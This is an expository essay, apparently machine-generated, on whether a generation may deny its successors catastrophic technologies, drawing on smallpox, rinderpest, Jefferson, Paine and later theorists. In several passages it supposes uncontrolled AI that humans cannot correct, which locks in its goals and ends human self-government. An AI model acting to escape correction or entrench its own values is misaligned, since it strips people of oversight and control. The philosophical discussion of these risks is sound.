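# Denying future generations access to catastrophic technologies: when it is justified

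## What it means to deny successors a technology

Some technologies could let a few people endanger everyone. Nuclear weapons and pathogens that can start a pandemic are examples, and much recent debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody can control. A generation that fears such a technology can try to keep it from later generations by banning it, destroying the materials, withholding the research or letting the skill die out. A *foreclosure* is an act by which one generation removes an option from later ones or makes it much harder to take. *Successors* are the people and governments who will hold power after those now deciding, whether or not they are already alive. The question of when foreclosure is justified belongs partly to political philosophy, because it concerns the authority of some people over others. It is also a practical question, because a foreclosure protects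 people only if it holds.

### Three parties

The governments of the United States and Russia have faced such a decision for decades, over whether to destroy their stocks of live variola virus. The virus causes smallpox, which killed up to 30% of the people who caught it and which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared eradicated in 1980. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, one laboratory in each country still holds live virus. Member states resolved in 1996 to destroy it, but the laboratories keep it under what WHO still calls temporary retention. WHO inspectors visited the American repository in April and May 2026.

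Suppose that both governments are now considering destroying their stocks of the virus, which are the last known to exist. The officials who decide to do so would be denying the virus to their successors. They would give it up too, but only for the few years they have left in office.

Their successors, who lose the option, are later governments and the health agencies and scientists who work for them. They would lose both a weapon and a research tool, and experts disagree about how useful the tool is. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report to its member states, says that most members of an advisory committee saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond the studies already under way or approved. The members were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. Most thought that work on antiviral drugs still did, and the committee wanted a second drug with a different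 mechanism from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved in 2018. WHO's *Progress reports*, which cover the committee's meeting in November 2024, say that Russia had since approved another antiviral, but that early data had also shown resistance to tecovirimat in rare patients who needed long treatment. The committee recommended that both laboratories keep working on new antivirals.

The remaining party is everyone an escaped or stolen virus would infect. These people have no say in which viruses a laboratory keeps. They are *third parties*, meaning people endangered by a technology they did not choose to use, including people born after its users.

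The parties are roles, and one person can fill two of them. A health minister in 2050 would lose the option of using the virus but would also be safer without it. A more serious complication is that third parties can lose from either decision. The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* quotes a 2014 piece in which the physician Gareth Williams argued for destruction because the virus was "pretty redundant as a research tool" and could do great damage if it escaped. Grant's *Researchers* reports the opposite case from three scientists led by Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who argued that synthetic biology now makes it possible to recreate the virus, so vaccine research must continue. If Damon's group is right, destroying the stock protects people from a laboratory accident but leaves them worse prepared for a deliberate attack. Judging which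 choice better protects third parties requires a forecast of which outbreak is more likely and how much the research would help.

### Two reasons for restricting people

The *harm principle* is the rule that a society may limit a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's "own good, either physical or moral" does not justify compulsion.

*Paternalism* is interfering with a person against their will on the ground that it will make that person better off or keep them from harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* includes compulsory seat belts as one example.

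Applied to generations, the two ideas give different reasons for the same act. A government might destroy the virus because a future laboratory could infect bystanders. This would be *protective foreclosure*, denying successors a technology because it endangers third parties. Or the government might destroy the virus because it expects later governments to be reckless and ruin themselves. This would be *intergenerational paternalism*, restricting successors' choices for their own good in the belief that they would choose badly. The protective reason has much wider appeal. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, a survey of how concern for the far future bears on political values, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) point out that even libertarians often allow interference with one person who threatens another's safety. But a generation consists of many people, so its "own good" is harder to separate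 from the good of others than a driver's is.

### How hard each means is to undo

A ban that parliament can soon repeal takes much less from successors than the complete loss of a skill. The usual ways of denying them a technology can be roughly ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Means | What successors would have to do to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Win a majority and repeal it |
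| Entrenched law or treaty | Assemble a supermajority to amend the law, or leave the treaty and bear the diplomatic cost |
| Destruction of materials | Find a surviving stock, or make the material again |
| Withheld research | Open the files, if any exist, or repeat the discovery, perhaps without knowing that there is something to discover |
| Lost know-how | Train people afresh through trial and error, even with the old documents in hand |

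Laws and treaties can forbid a technology without removing successors' ability to develop it. If the laboratories and staff are still there, successors can start work as soon as they repeal the law. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whose argument Barrett and Schmidt summarise, holds that present governments do not rule over future people at all, since future people can repeal or modify any law passed now. This describes ordinary statutes well but entrenched laws less well, because a minority can block their repeal. An amendment to the United States Constitution, for example, normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Barrett and Schmidt add that institutions tend to persist even without such barriers, because earlier decisions constrain later ones. An agency that enforces a ban will have staff and allies with an interest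 in its survival.

In the lower rows of the table, successors face a different kind of obstacle, because a vote cannot restore a destroyed virus. How far the destruction sets them back depends on what information survives. The Pirbright Institute, a British centre for research on animal diseases, held the largest archive of rinderpest virus, which caused a cattle plague that could kill every animal in a susceptible herd. A global campaign had eradicated the disease by 2011, and in June 2019 the institute's scientists destroyed the last of the archive. It had made up most of the world's laboratory samples, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. The Pirbright Institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) explains that the scientists first recorded the virus's full genetic sequence, so that they could remove the hazard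 and keep the biological data.

That precaution also lets successors recover what was destroyed, at least in principle. Pirbright was also not the only holder of rinderpest virus. The Pirbright Institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next* lists approved facilities in Japan, France, Ethiopia, the United States and China. For smallpox, WHO told its member states in 2019 that synthetic biology makes it possible to create variola virus from public information with common laboratory procedures. Destroying a stock would hinder successors far more if they had to rebuild an industry to remake the material, as they would with enriched uranium.

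Withheld research ranks below destroyed materials because successors may not know it exists. People who have heard of smallpox can try to recreate it, but nobody can set out to recover a technique they have never heard of. Lost know-how comes last because it depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and contact and cannot fully write down. Once the last practitioner dies, nobody is left to pass the skill on, whereas a secret file still has an owner who could release it. This part of the order is the least certain. A discovery that nobody wrote down may take longer to repeat than a skill takes to relearn, and one that many laboratories are close to making may stay hidden for only a few months.

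In practice, governments use several means at once. WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to produce live variola virus from DNA, and they allow no laboratory outside the two repositories to hold more than 20% of the genome. If the repositories' stocks were destroyed, a later government that wanted to recreate the virus within the rules would first have to change them. A comparable effort against dangerous AI might combine a treaty with the deletion of trained models, controls on specialised chips and secrecy about training methods, and successors would have to undo each part separately.

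How long a ban is meant to last is separate from how hard it is to reverse. A *permanent ban* is meant never to be lifted, but if a parliament passes it as an ordinary statute, the next parliament can repeal it. A *revisable ban* states how, when or on what evidence successors may lift it, but lifting it may be of little use if the last engineers retire while it is in force. Reversing a ban lawfully is also different from breaking it. A careless laboratory can immediately ignore a rule that a careful government could repeal in a month, whereas the loss of materials or skill hinders both of them. This is much of the reason people who fear a single defector are drawn to the harsher means, and it is also why those means burden honest successors so heavily.

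### Doing nothing also forecloses

A government that leaves the rinderpest virus in the freezer is making a choice, as is one that acts to foreclose a technology. Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at The Pirbright Institute, thought the biggest risk of the disease's return came from accidental escape, which could happen even if no one was working on the stored virus.

A large enough catastrophe would take away nearly all the options of those who live after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people now alive hold a permanent, one-way power over those who will live later. They can leave later people with an inadequate range of options, and could conceivably make a decision that ends human life. In *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, the legal theorist Gianluigi Palombella (2023) tries to turn this into a principle. He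 argues that every generation is entitled to dispose of its own present, and that because this entitlement does not depend on when a generation lives, none may dispose of someone else's future. His examples are nuclear disaster and global warming. People born into a world ruined by either would have no present to dispose of in any real sense.

AI could also take options away from successors without killing anyone. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and *uncontrolled AI* is AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and that humans cannot reliably correct. Barrett and Schmidt describe the worry that a very powerful AI system might entrench its initial goals or values for the long term. That would be *lock-in*, a state of affairs that later people cannot practically change. Successors would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but they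 could not repeal what had been locked in. By contrast, a ban on superintelligence removes one large option and leaves successors in charge of the rest.

A ban takes its option away for certain, however, while the catastrophe is only a risk. Let *B* stand for the value of the options that a ban removes and *C* for the value of those that a catastrophe would remove. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the ban and *q* the chance with it. Then, roughly, the ban leaves successors with more when

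(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *B*.

If a catastrophe would harm successors a thousand times as much as the ban would, the ban has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand to do more good than harm. That seems a low bar, which is why people who think extinction possible are impatient with talk of lost options. But nobody has measured *p* or *q* for superintelligence, and a ban that drives work into secret laboratories could make *q* larger than *p*. Enforcement might also need a state so strong that it produced lock-in of its own, which would add to *B*. Some people reject the whole calculation because they think deliberately taking a choice from someone is a different kind of act from exposing them to a risk. Still, a generation can't avoid responsibility by declining to decide, because the objection "you are removing their options" applies to permitting a technology as well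 as to banning it. The argument has to be about which options would be lost and how likely the loss is.

### How soon successors arrive

Most foreclosures begin between generations whose lives overlap, though much of the philosophical literature on future generations concerns people centuries away. The one-way power that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes is most complete between people whose lives never overlap, while among contemporaries power shifts back and forth. Some of the people who will inherit a ban are at school while ministers draft it, and others are already in the opposition. They can object before the ban passes, which bears on its legitimacy, and may be able to repeal it soon afterwards. In 1996 the member states set June 1999 as the date for destroying the smallpox virus, so even a three-year delay could leave the final step to other ministers.

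The interval may be just as short for AI. If superintelligence is a few years away, a government that bans it now will pass the ban to its successors within an election or two, and they will have to decide whether to keep it while most of the people who enacted it are still alive. They may know much more about the danger than their predecessors did, or face much stronger pressure to lift the ban. The near-term risks then include *wrongful lifting*, which means ending a ban while the technology is still too dangerous, and a mistaken ban that successors cannot undo.

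### Where people divide

People hold five competing views on when a generation may deny its successors a technology. The first is that no generation may bind the next. The second is that a generation may protect the people whom its successors would endanger. The third is that humanity should give up certain technologies for good, the fourth is that a ban must stay open to revision, and the fifth is that lasting bans do more harm than good. People disagree about whether denying access is protection or paternalism, whether successors will judge better or worse than people do now, and whether anyone can close off access and later reopen it.

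## The view that no generation may bind the next

People who hold this view think that the living may settle their own affairs but not those of later generations. A government therefore has no right to destroy its smallpox virus to keep it from later governments, even if its fears about them are sound. The classic statements of the view date from the first years of the French Revolution and concern public debt, hereditary office and constitutions rather than weapons.

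### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from a premise he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A *usufruct* is a right to use property and take its produce without using up the property itself. Jefferson argued that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, and the land goes back to society. His child or creditor may get it next, but only under that society's laws. No one therefore has a natural right to charge land with debts that outlive him. If he did, he might spend several generations' income from the land in advance, and it would then belong to the dead instead of the living.

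Jefferson then extended the argument from one man to a whole society, whose rights he took to be the sum of its members' rights. A society's legislature can make heirs pay their parents' debts, but he saw no such authority between generations, so he compared their relationship to that of independent nations. If French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France, he thought, the living French would not have to hand their country to the Genoese.

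To turn this into a number of years, he first pictured a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real populations change daily, so he replaced the shrinking term with a constant one, under which a decision is valid until half of the adults alive when it was made have died. He took the ages at death of 23,994 people from a table by the French naturalist Buffon and modelled a society with that many births a year and those lifespans. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of these adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that to enforce it longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

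Under Jefferson's rule, a ban on a dangerous technology could run for decades before it needed a fresh vote. He calculated the term from Buffon's mortality table, and because adults now live longer than the people in that table, the same calculation would give a longer term today.

Jefferson thought laws should lapse even though the next generation could repeal them, because the power of repeal is less useful than it seems. He argued that representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, and bribes and private interests lead members astray, so a majority may want an old law gone for years without managing to repeal it.

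Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, thought it was enough that each generation could repeal the laws it inherited. Edmund Burke had cited a declaration in which the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament has the right or the power to do this, because no generation owns the ones that follow. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. He accepted an old law that the living could repeal but do not, because it draws its force from their consent. He considered a law declared unrepealable void, because it leaves no room for consent. So Paine would let an ordinary statute against a technology stand indefinitely, while Jefferson would make it expire, and both would reject a ban that could never be repealed.

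### Madison's doubts

James Madison, then a member of the first United States Congress, replied to Jefferson in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), calling the idea a great one but doubting that governments could live by it. He argued that a constitution that ended on a fixed date would lose the respect that age brings, encourage factions and risk a period with no lawful government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. People who wanted to renew the old arrangement would fight people who wanted to redraw it, and property would lose value as the date approached. Madison preferred to infer tacit assent wherever nobody openly dissents. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule has no basis, since nobody born into a society ever agreed to obey its majority.

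The gap between a law's expiry and its renewal is a more serious worry for dangerous technology than for most of what Madison had in mind. If a tax law lapses for six months, the treasury loses some revenue, but during a similar lapse in a ban on engineered pathogens, a laboratory may release something that no later law can recall. Anyone who wanted the ban gone would also have known the expiry date for years.

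Madison also disputed the premise about the earth. He argued that nature gives the living the earth in its natural state, but that they also inherit improvements the dead made and owe something in return. Some debts benefit posterity, such as money borrowed to repel a conquest whose evils would last for generations. His test was whether the burdens left by the dead exceed the benefits.

Madison's test applies fairly well to foreclosing a technology. The people who eradicated smallpox left their successors an enormous benefit, and giving up the last stocks of virus might be a reasonable burden to impose in return. A generation that bans superintelligence has a weaker claim, because the benefit it leaves is safety from a danger whose size nobody knows. Madison doubted that many national debts would pass his test. Despite his objections to Jefferson's principle, he hoped that legislators would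 keep it in view as "a salutary curb" on the living, to stop them from placing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors.

### Ruling people one will never meet

*Generational sovereignty* is a generation's authority, and its real power, to decide its own affairs. Axel Gosseries has written most of the recent work that separates the two. In *Generational Sovereignty* (2016), he starts with three notions of sovereignty and bases his main claim on two of them. Jurisdictional sovereignty is the legal authority to make the rules, and effective sovereignty is what a generation can actually bring about. He argues that most proposed institutions for protecting future generations would share effective sovereignty more fairly and would limit anyone's jurisdiction only a little.

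A generation may be unable to take jurisdiction from its successors at all. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, counts someone as ruling only if they both lay down rules and enforce them, and he compares rule over the future with a state's attempts to rule people abroad. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to do something in another country, and it can enforce that law without sending police across the border, because the offender may come home or own a house in France that the authorities can seize. People who pass a law in 2021 have no such means of enforcing it in 2115, because neither they nor the offender can travel through time. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If the Armenians of 2114 repeal it, the people who passed it can do nothing. In his view,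 they have left their successors a rule but do not rule them. Beckman claims that present governments do not rule future people for the same reason, that only people alive at the time can enforce a law.

The example leaves out the generations in between, which overlap with those on either side. Gosseries thinks that overlap makes inherited rules "sticky" and hard to change, but that it gives the dead no power. If an old constitution is hard to amend, it is because some living people want to keep it or its amendment procedure. His other example is a foreign debt left by a generation now dead. A country cannot simply renounce the debt, because living creditors abroad will insist on payment.

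A treaty against a technology would work much like the debt. A government that wanted to leave in 2060, even under a withdrawal clause, would have to deal with other governments of 2060, and the diplomats who signed in 2030 would hardly matter. People who complained that the dead were ruling them would be wrong about who their opponents were. Jefferson could still answer that inherited rules give those opponents an unearned advantage, because whoever wants change has to do all the work. Gosseries's argument defeats the claim that the dead rule, but the rules remain just as hard to change.

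### Owners or co-authors

Jefferson's question reappears in a modern dispute about who owns a constitution. In a 2023 book, the Italian philosopher Alessandro Ferrara distinguished a *serial* from a *sequential* view. On the serial view, each living generation owns the constitution as a buyer owns a second-hand car, and need not use it as earlier owners did. On the sequential view, which Ferrara defends, past, present and future generations are its co-authors. The living may amend it only on terms that all generations, as free and equal, could accept, a requirement he calls vertical reciprocity. Azmanova (2024) explains that he was concerned about populism, which treats today's electorate as the whole people. In *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty*, Ferrara (2025) says that he used vertical reciprocity in the book to support the American philosopher John Rawls's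 claim that a constitution's essential elements are implicitly beyond amendment.

Ferrara objects to the serial view partly because of its consequences. He imagines six successive generations that each overturn the institutions they inherited, say from a presidential to a parliamentary system and back. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, agrees that this could be a bad way to live, since it would be expensive and would frighten off investors, but he denies that any of the six would have acted illegitimately. He compares them to a person who rewrites the instructions for her own medical care, where the latest version counts. He also argues that the dead should have no vote on what happens now, because it cannot affect them in any significant way. Gosseries still thinks that the living may have good reason to follow inherited amendment rules for the sake of stability,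 but they do not owe this to the people who wrote the rules.

He seems right to separate legitimacy from wisdom. A parliament may have every right to lift a ban on a technology and still do something terrible by lifting it. Successors' authority over a technology is therefore no reason to be relaxed about how they use it.

Ferrara makes a stronger argument in *Sovereignty Across Generations*. According to Pellegrino (2025), he objects there that the serial view cannot rule out a republic in which the living, for their own benefit, deliberately encroach on the freedom and rights of later people. Pellegrino takes this seriously but thinks that Ferrara's remedy privileges the founders, who write without inherited constraints while everyone later must respect what they wrote. The first generation to ban a technology would be in much the same position if its ban became an unamendable essential.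 Pellegrino proposes instead that every generation should have full power to remake its institutions, so long as it respects the freedom of the generations after it.

### Kind masters

Political philosophers in the republican tradition express this complaint in terms of *domination*, which is power over people who cannot control or contest it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the standard modern account, in which a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. On this account, a generation that removes an option for its successors' benefit may dominate them even if they would have been grateful.

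Future people look like an extreme case of domination, because they cannot vote against, sue or strike against anyone who acts before their birth. Santoro (2025) uses this point against Ferrara in *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, arguing that people who do not exist cannot be parties to a reciprocal agreement, so what Ferrara presents as shared authorship may become "temporal domination". Pellegrino makes a similar charge against a constitution whose core the living can never lawfully replace.

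If merely having one-way power is domination, though, every generation dominates the next whatever it does. A government that keeps the smallpox virus has as much unchecked power over people born in 2100 as one that destroys it. Republicans therefore need to consider what successors can contest. Later generations can contest a ban if they inherit a record of its reasons and a way to repeal it, but they cannot contest a secret decision to suppress a line of research.

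### Binding oneself and binding others

Defenders of lasting constraints often answer that a people can bind itself, as a sensible person does. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took his model from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This is *precommitment*, restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly at a particular moment. Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, used the idea against Jefferson and Paine in a 1988 essay, "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy". He argued that inherited rules also enable people to act. A generation that inherits a working way of holding elections can make other decisions without having to invent one first.

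A ban on a weapon can work as precommitment. Ministers who renounce it in peacetime may fear what they would do in a war, and may make sure they could not build it in time.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the precommitment model fits weakness of will but fits politics badly. A drinker who gives a friend her car keys before a party knows what she ought to do but doubts that she will do it. Citizens who turn against a constitutional rule may instead have come to think it wrong. Holding them to it then keeps one group's opinion in force over another's, which is binding others rather than protecting oneself from temptation. Elster partly accepted this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), acknowledging that constitution-makers often mean to bind other people.

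Waldron's objection grows stronger as a ban ages. Four years after a ban on superintelligence passes, nearly all voters will have been voters when it passed. Those who supported it are living under their own decision, though the minority who opposed it are not. After sixty years, hardly anyone alive will have agreed to the ban, so its defenders can no longer call it self-restraint. Holmes's argument holds up longer, but it works best for procedures that people use to make decisions. A ban on a particular technology gives later generations no such procedure. At most it helps keep them alive to use the procedures they have, and the case for the ban then rests on the technology's danger.

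### Forbidden islands and destroyed islands

Gosseries points out that destroying an island keeps people off it much more certainly than forbidding entry does. Many democratic theorists hold that people are entitled to a say only in laws they are subject to. By that principle, banning entry would raise a question of legitimacy but destroying the island would not. Gosseries finds this absurd, and asks why a decision about the colour of future ice cream should need democratic legitimacy when a decision about humanity's survival does not.

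He uses the term "enforcement through deprivation" for cases where lawmakers remove the means of breaking a law, and one of his examples is opposition to research on some forms of AI. This can still work after the lawmakers are dead, though he admits that it stretches the ordinary idea of enforcement.

The ways of denying later generations a technology differ in how much jurisdiction and effective power they take away. An ordinary statute takes very little of either while the expertise survives, and an entrenched constitutional clause takes some jurisdiction. *Constitutions and Future Generations* (Gosseries 2008) calls constitutions "double-edged swords" because the provisions that protect later people also restrict them. If a stock has been destroyed or the expertise has been lost, later generations keep all their jurisdiction and lose only effective power.

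Paine asked whether the living could repeal what they inherited, but when a skill has been lost, there may be no law to repeal. His test would therefore have the strange result of allowing the harshest means of denying access to a technology while ruling out a supermajority rule. Nor could he say that the living consent to the loss by leaving things as they are, since they have no way to change them. Jefferson's version handles this case better because it gives the living only a usufruct, which does not allow them to use up the property, whether or not a law is involved.

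But a rule against taking any effective power from later generations would forbid most of ordinary life. Every generation burns fuel, builds on fields and lets some crafts die. The German Constitutional Court's order of March 2021 on the Federal Climate Change Act, which Gosseries quotes, suggests a possible limit. The Act allowed so many emissions before 2030 that it substantially narrowed the options for reducing them afterwards. The court found that this violated fundamental rights because it endangered practically every kind of freedom they protect. It objected to a large, one-sided loss that affected most of life. By that standard, destroying the smallpox stocks would take little from later generations, especially if they could synthesise the virus. Letting all knowledge of nuclear engineering die would take much more, because they would lose power stations and medical isotopes as well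 as the bomb.

### A generation that ends the next one's sovereignty

Suppose a government in the 2040s repeals an inherited ban and builds uncontrolled AI, and humans permanently lose the ability to direct their own affairs. People born in 2050 would have no jurisdiction and no effective power, because the generation of the 2040s used its sovereignty to end theirs. The generation of the 2020s might have prevented this by destroying the means of building such AI, but on a strict reading of Paine it had no right to do so.

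The people of 2050 cannot defend themselves before they are born, and many of the people who wrote the ban in the 2020s will be dead by the time it is repealed. Because they cannot legally punish people in the future, they can enforce the ban only by denying later generations access to the technology.

The problem gets worse over many generations. If each generation has the same independent chance *r* of ending its successors' sovereignty, the chance that sovereignty survives *n* generations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 5%, sovereignty has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations. If a foreclosure cut *r* to 1%, the chance would be about 82%. These values of *r* are invented, and a real risk would vary between generations. Still, someone who cares about every generation's sovereignty has a reason to deny some generations one option.

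A defender of the view can reject this adding up, since respect for other people's authority may be a limit on what one does rather than a quantity to maximise. Similarly, a judge may not jail an innocent woman to prevent two kidnappings. Paine would add that every generation is competent to deal with whatever its own circumstances require. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must be ready to leave in place the means of permanently ending self-government, even while expecting someone to use them.

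A more promising approach is to ask what a generation's sovereignty includes. Paine's principle applies to every generation. If people in the 2020s have no property in the people of the 2040s, then people in the 2040s have none in the people of 2050 and never had a right to end their self-government. Jefferson's usufruct supports the same conclusion, and in an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, an English reformer, he exempted "the inherent and unalienable rights of man" from what a new majority may change. Pellegrino includes the limit in his definition of a generation's power. Even Mill, who gave people wide freedom to harm themselves, denied that it extended to selling oneself into slavery, and a generation that ended later self-government would be giving up other people's freedom. A foreclosure that prevented only this act would take from successors a power they had no right to.

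That concession is real but narrow, because it covers acts that would end later people's sovereignty, and most dangerous technologies only might. When the outcome is uncertain, people in the 2020s who impose a ban substitute their own estimate of the risk for their successors', which is close to what Paine called tyranny. Dangerous and safe uses may also need the same chips and skills, so destroying these would prevent both. Someone who holds that no generation may bind the next can therefore support a ban on uncontrolled AI, but would have to oppose any measure that still withheld superintelligence from successors who had learned to control it.

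## The view that a generation may protect those whom its successors would endanger

People who hold this view start with the third parties, such as everyone whom a virus would infect if a laboratory released it in 2050. On this view, the present generation may put the virus out of the laboratory's reach for much the same reason that a passer-by may grab a gun from someone aiming it at a stranger. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

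1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on people without their consent needs a justification.
2. Some technologies let a few people impose such a risk on everyone.
3. The people at risk cannot protect themselves in time.
4. The present generation can prevent the risk at an acceptable cost.
5. So the present generation may deny its successors the technology.

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Premise 1 leaves open whether successors would have a justification, and a health agency that keeps a virus to develop a drug might well have one. Defenders therefore have to add the premise that the people they want to stop would have no justification. Much of the dispute over particular technologies is about whether that premise is true.

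### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's harm principle in detail in *Harm to Others* (1984). He counted people as harmed only when someone wrongs them by setting back their interests. He thought that preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal law if the law would probably work and no equally effective measure would be less burdensome. For conduct that only might cause harm, he weighed the size of the harm, its likelihood and the value of the conduct. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before a legislature may forbid the conduct, so a 1% chance of a pandemic can justify a prohibition that the same chance of a broken window cannot.

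This weighing does not explain how a risk can wrong someone who is not hurt. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Smith thinks the man still seems to have violated the stranger's rights, since no amount of pleasure for the man could justify what he did, and a third party would have been justified in using force to stop him.

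It is hard to say which risks people have a right against. Someone who makes toast exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in a fire, so a right against all risk would forbid making toast. A right against only large risks would allow too much. Suppose the man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, and only one of them is loaded, with a single bullet. The stranger's chance of dying is then below one in 500,000, but Smith thinks force would still be permissible.

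Applying a risk threshold to each person separately also gives strange results when many people share a danger. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each face a one-in-a-million chance. If those risks are independent, the chance that the river harms someone is about 63%, but no individual's risk is large enough to count. In a pandemic the risks are not independent, because an outbreak tends to infect either very few people or millions. But it would be just as odd to judge a laboratory less harshly because it spread its danger over the whole world.

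McCarthy answers that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make this permissible. Smith doubts that a wish for toast could ever outweigh a right, and proposes that risk has two meanings, one based on probability and the other on what would normally happen. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, offers a condition that is easier to apply to technologies. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. A laboratory that makes viruses more contagious meets it only if people far away who would die in a pandemic can expect a share of the vaccines.

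### Whether anyone has done wrong yet

One objection is that the man with the revolver is already pulling the trigger, while the governments of 2050 have done nothing. Most of them might never misuse the technology. Restricting them now looks like punishing people for a crime they have not committed.

But a foreclosure is prevention rather than punishment, and even Mill allowed governments to prevent crimes. In *On Liberty* he argued that a government could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because people also need it for innocent purposes, he preferred warning labels and a register of buyers. He also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it. So the objection fails when a foreclosure takes away something with only harmful uses, but it keeps some force when innocent successors would also lose something.

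It also does not matter that many of the potential victims do not exist yet. In *Last Opportunities* (2015), the American philosopher Henry Shue argues that we can have a duty to someone before that person exists. He gives the example of a parent who needs 25 years to save for a daughter's education and so has to begin before she is born if she will start university at about 21. He applies this to climate change, where some catastrophes are "preventable now but no longer preventable later", and thinks the chance to save the West Antarctic ice sheet has probably already gone. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen is similar, because no later government can make everyone forget it.

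Shue also denies that carrying on as before amounts to doing nothing. In an essay quoted in the blog post *Shue on intergenerational climate responsibility and vulnerability* (2020), he says that carrying on inflicts danger on people who are at our mercy and cannot reach us. This applies most directly to hazards that the present generation made itself. Scientists who engineer a virus and leave it in a freezer have created a danger for later people, and they would remove that danger by destroying the virus. Shue's essay "Bequeathing Hazards" separates future people's rights to physical security from their property rights, which matters because leaving people richer can make up for lost property but not for a lost life. *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* (Davidson 2008) similarly bases governments' authority to limit climate damage on future people's rights to both bodily integrity and property.

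The case is different if successors would have to invent the technology themselves. The present generation would then be like the passer-by, because it would be stopping one group of future people from endangering another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice leaves aside how to settle conflicts between the claims of nearer and more remote generations, and foreclosing the technology involves such a conflict. Someone who accepts all of Shue's argument about emissions could still doubt that people in the 2020s should settle a conflict between people in the 2040s and people in the 2080s.

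It is also unclear who benefits from a ban. A ban passed in 2030 would change careers, moves and marriages, so different people would be alive in 2080 than if the ban had failed. If the ban fails and a laboratory kills a woman in 2080, it is odd to say that the ban would have been better for her, because she might never have existed under it. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Defenders can reply that she has a right not to be killed, whoever she is, and that preventing such killings is a good reason for a ban even if it benefits no particular person in 2080. The problem hardly arises for dangers in the next decade or two, since most of the people at risk are already alive.

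### Why successors' own laws may not protect everyone

Later generations will have their own parliaments and police, and may know more about the danger than anyone does now, so it can seem presumptuous not to let them handle it through their own laws. Defenders of the view usually reply that good laws in most places may not be enough when a single release can cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that fifty laboratories in 2050 can each make a dangerous pathogen, and that each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. Each has a 99% chance of holding back, and the chance that all fifty hold back is 0.99^50, or about 61%. There is therefore about a 39% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general, if *n* actors each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that someone makes it is

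1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% is each laboratory's chance per year and nothing else changes, the total over ten years is more than 99%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone wants the common good. In their model, each person estimates a project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the errors below zero, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half. The average of the four estimates may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic person decides whether the project goes ahead. This tendency of harmful projects to go ahead when any one of many people can start them is the *unilateralist's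 curse*.

One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have kept the same secret for the same reason, but their silence could not make up for his disclosure.

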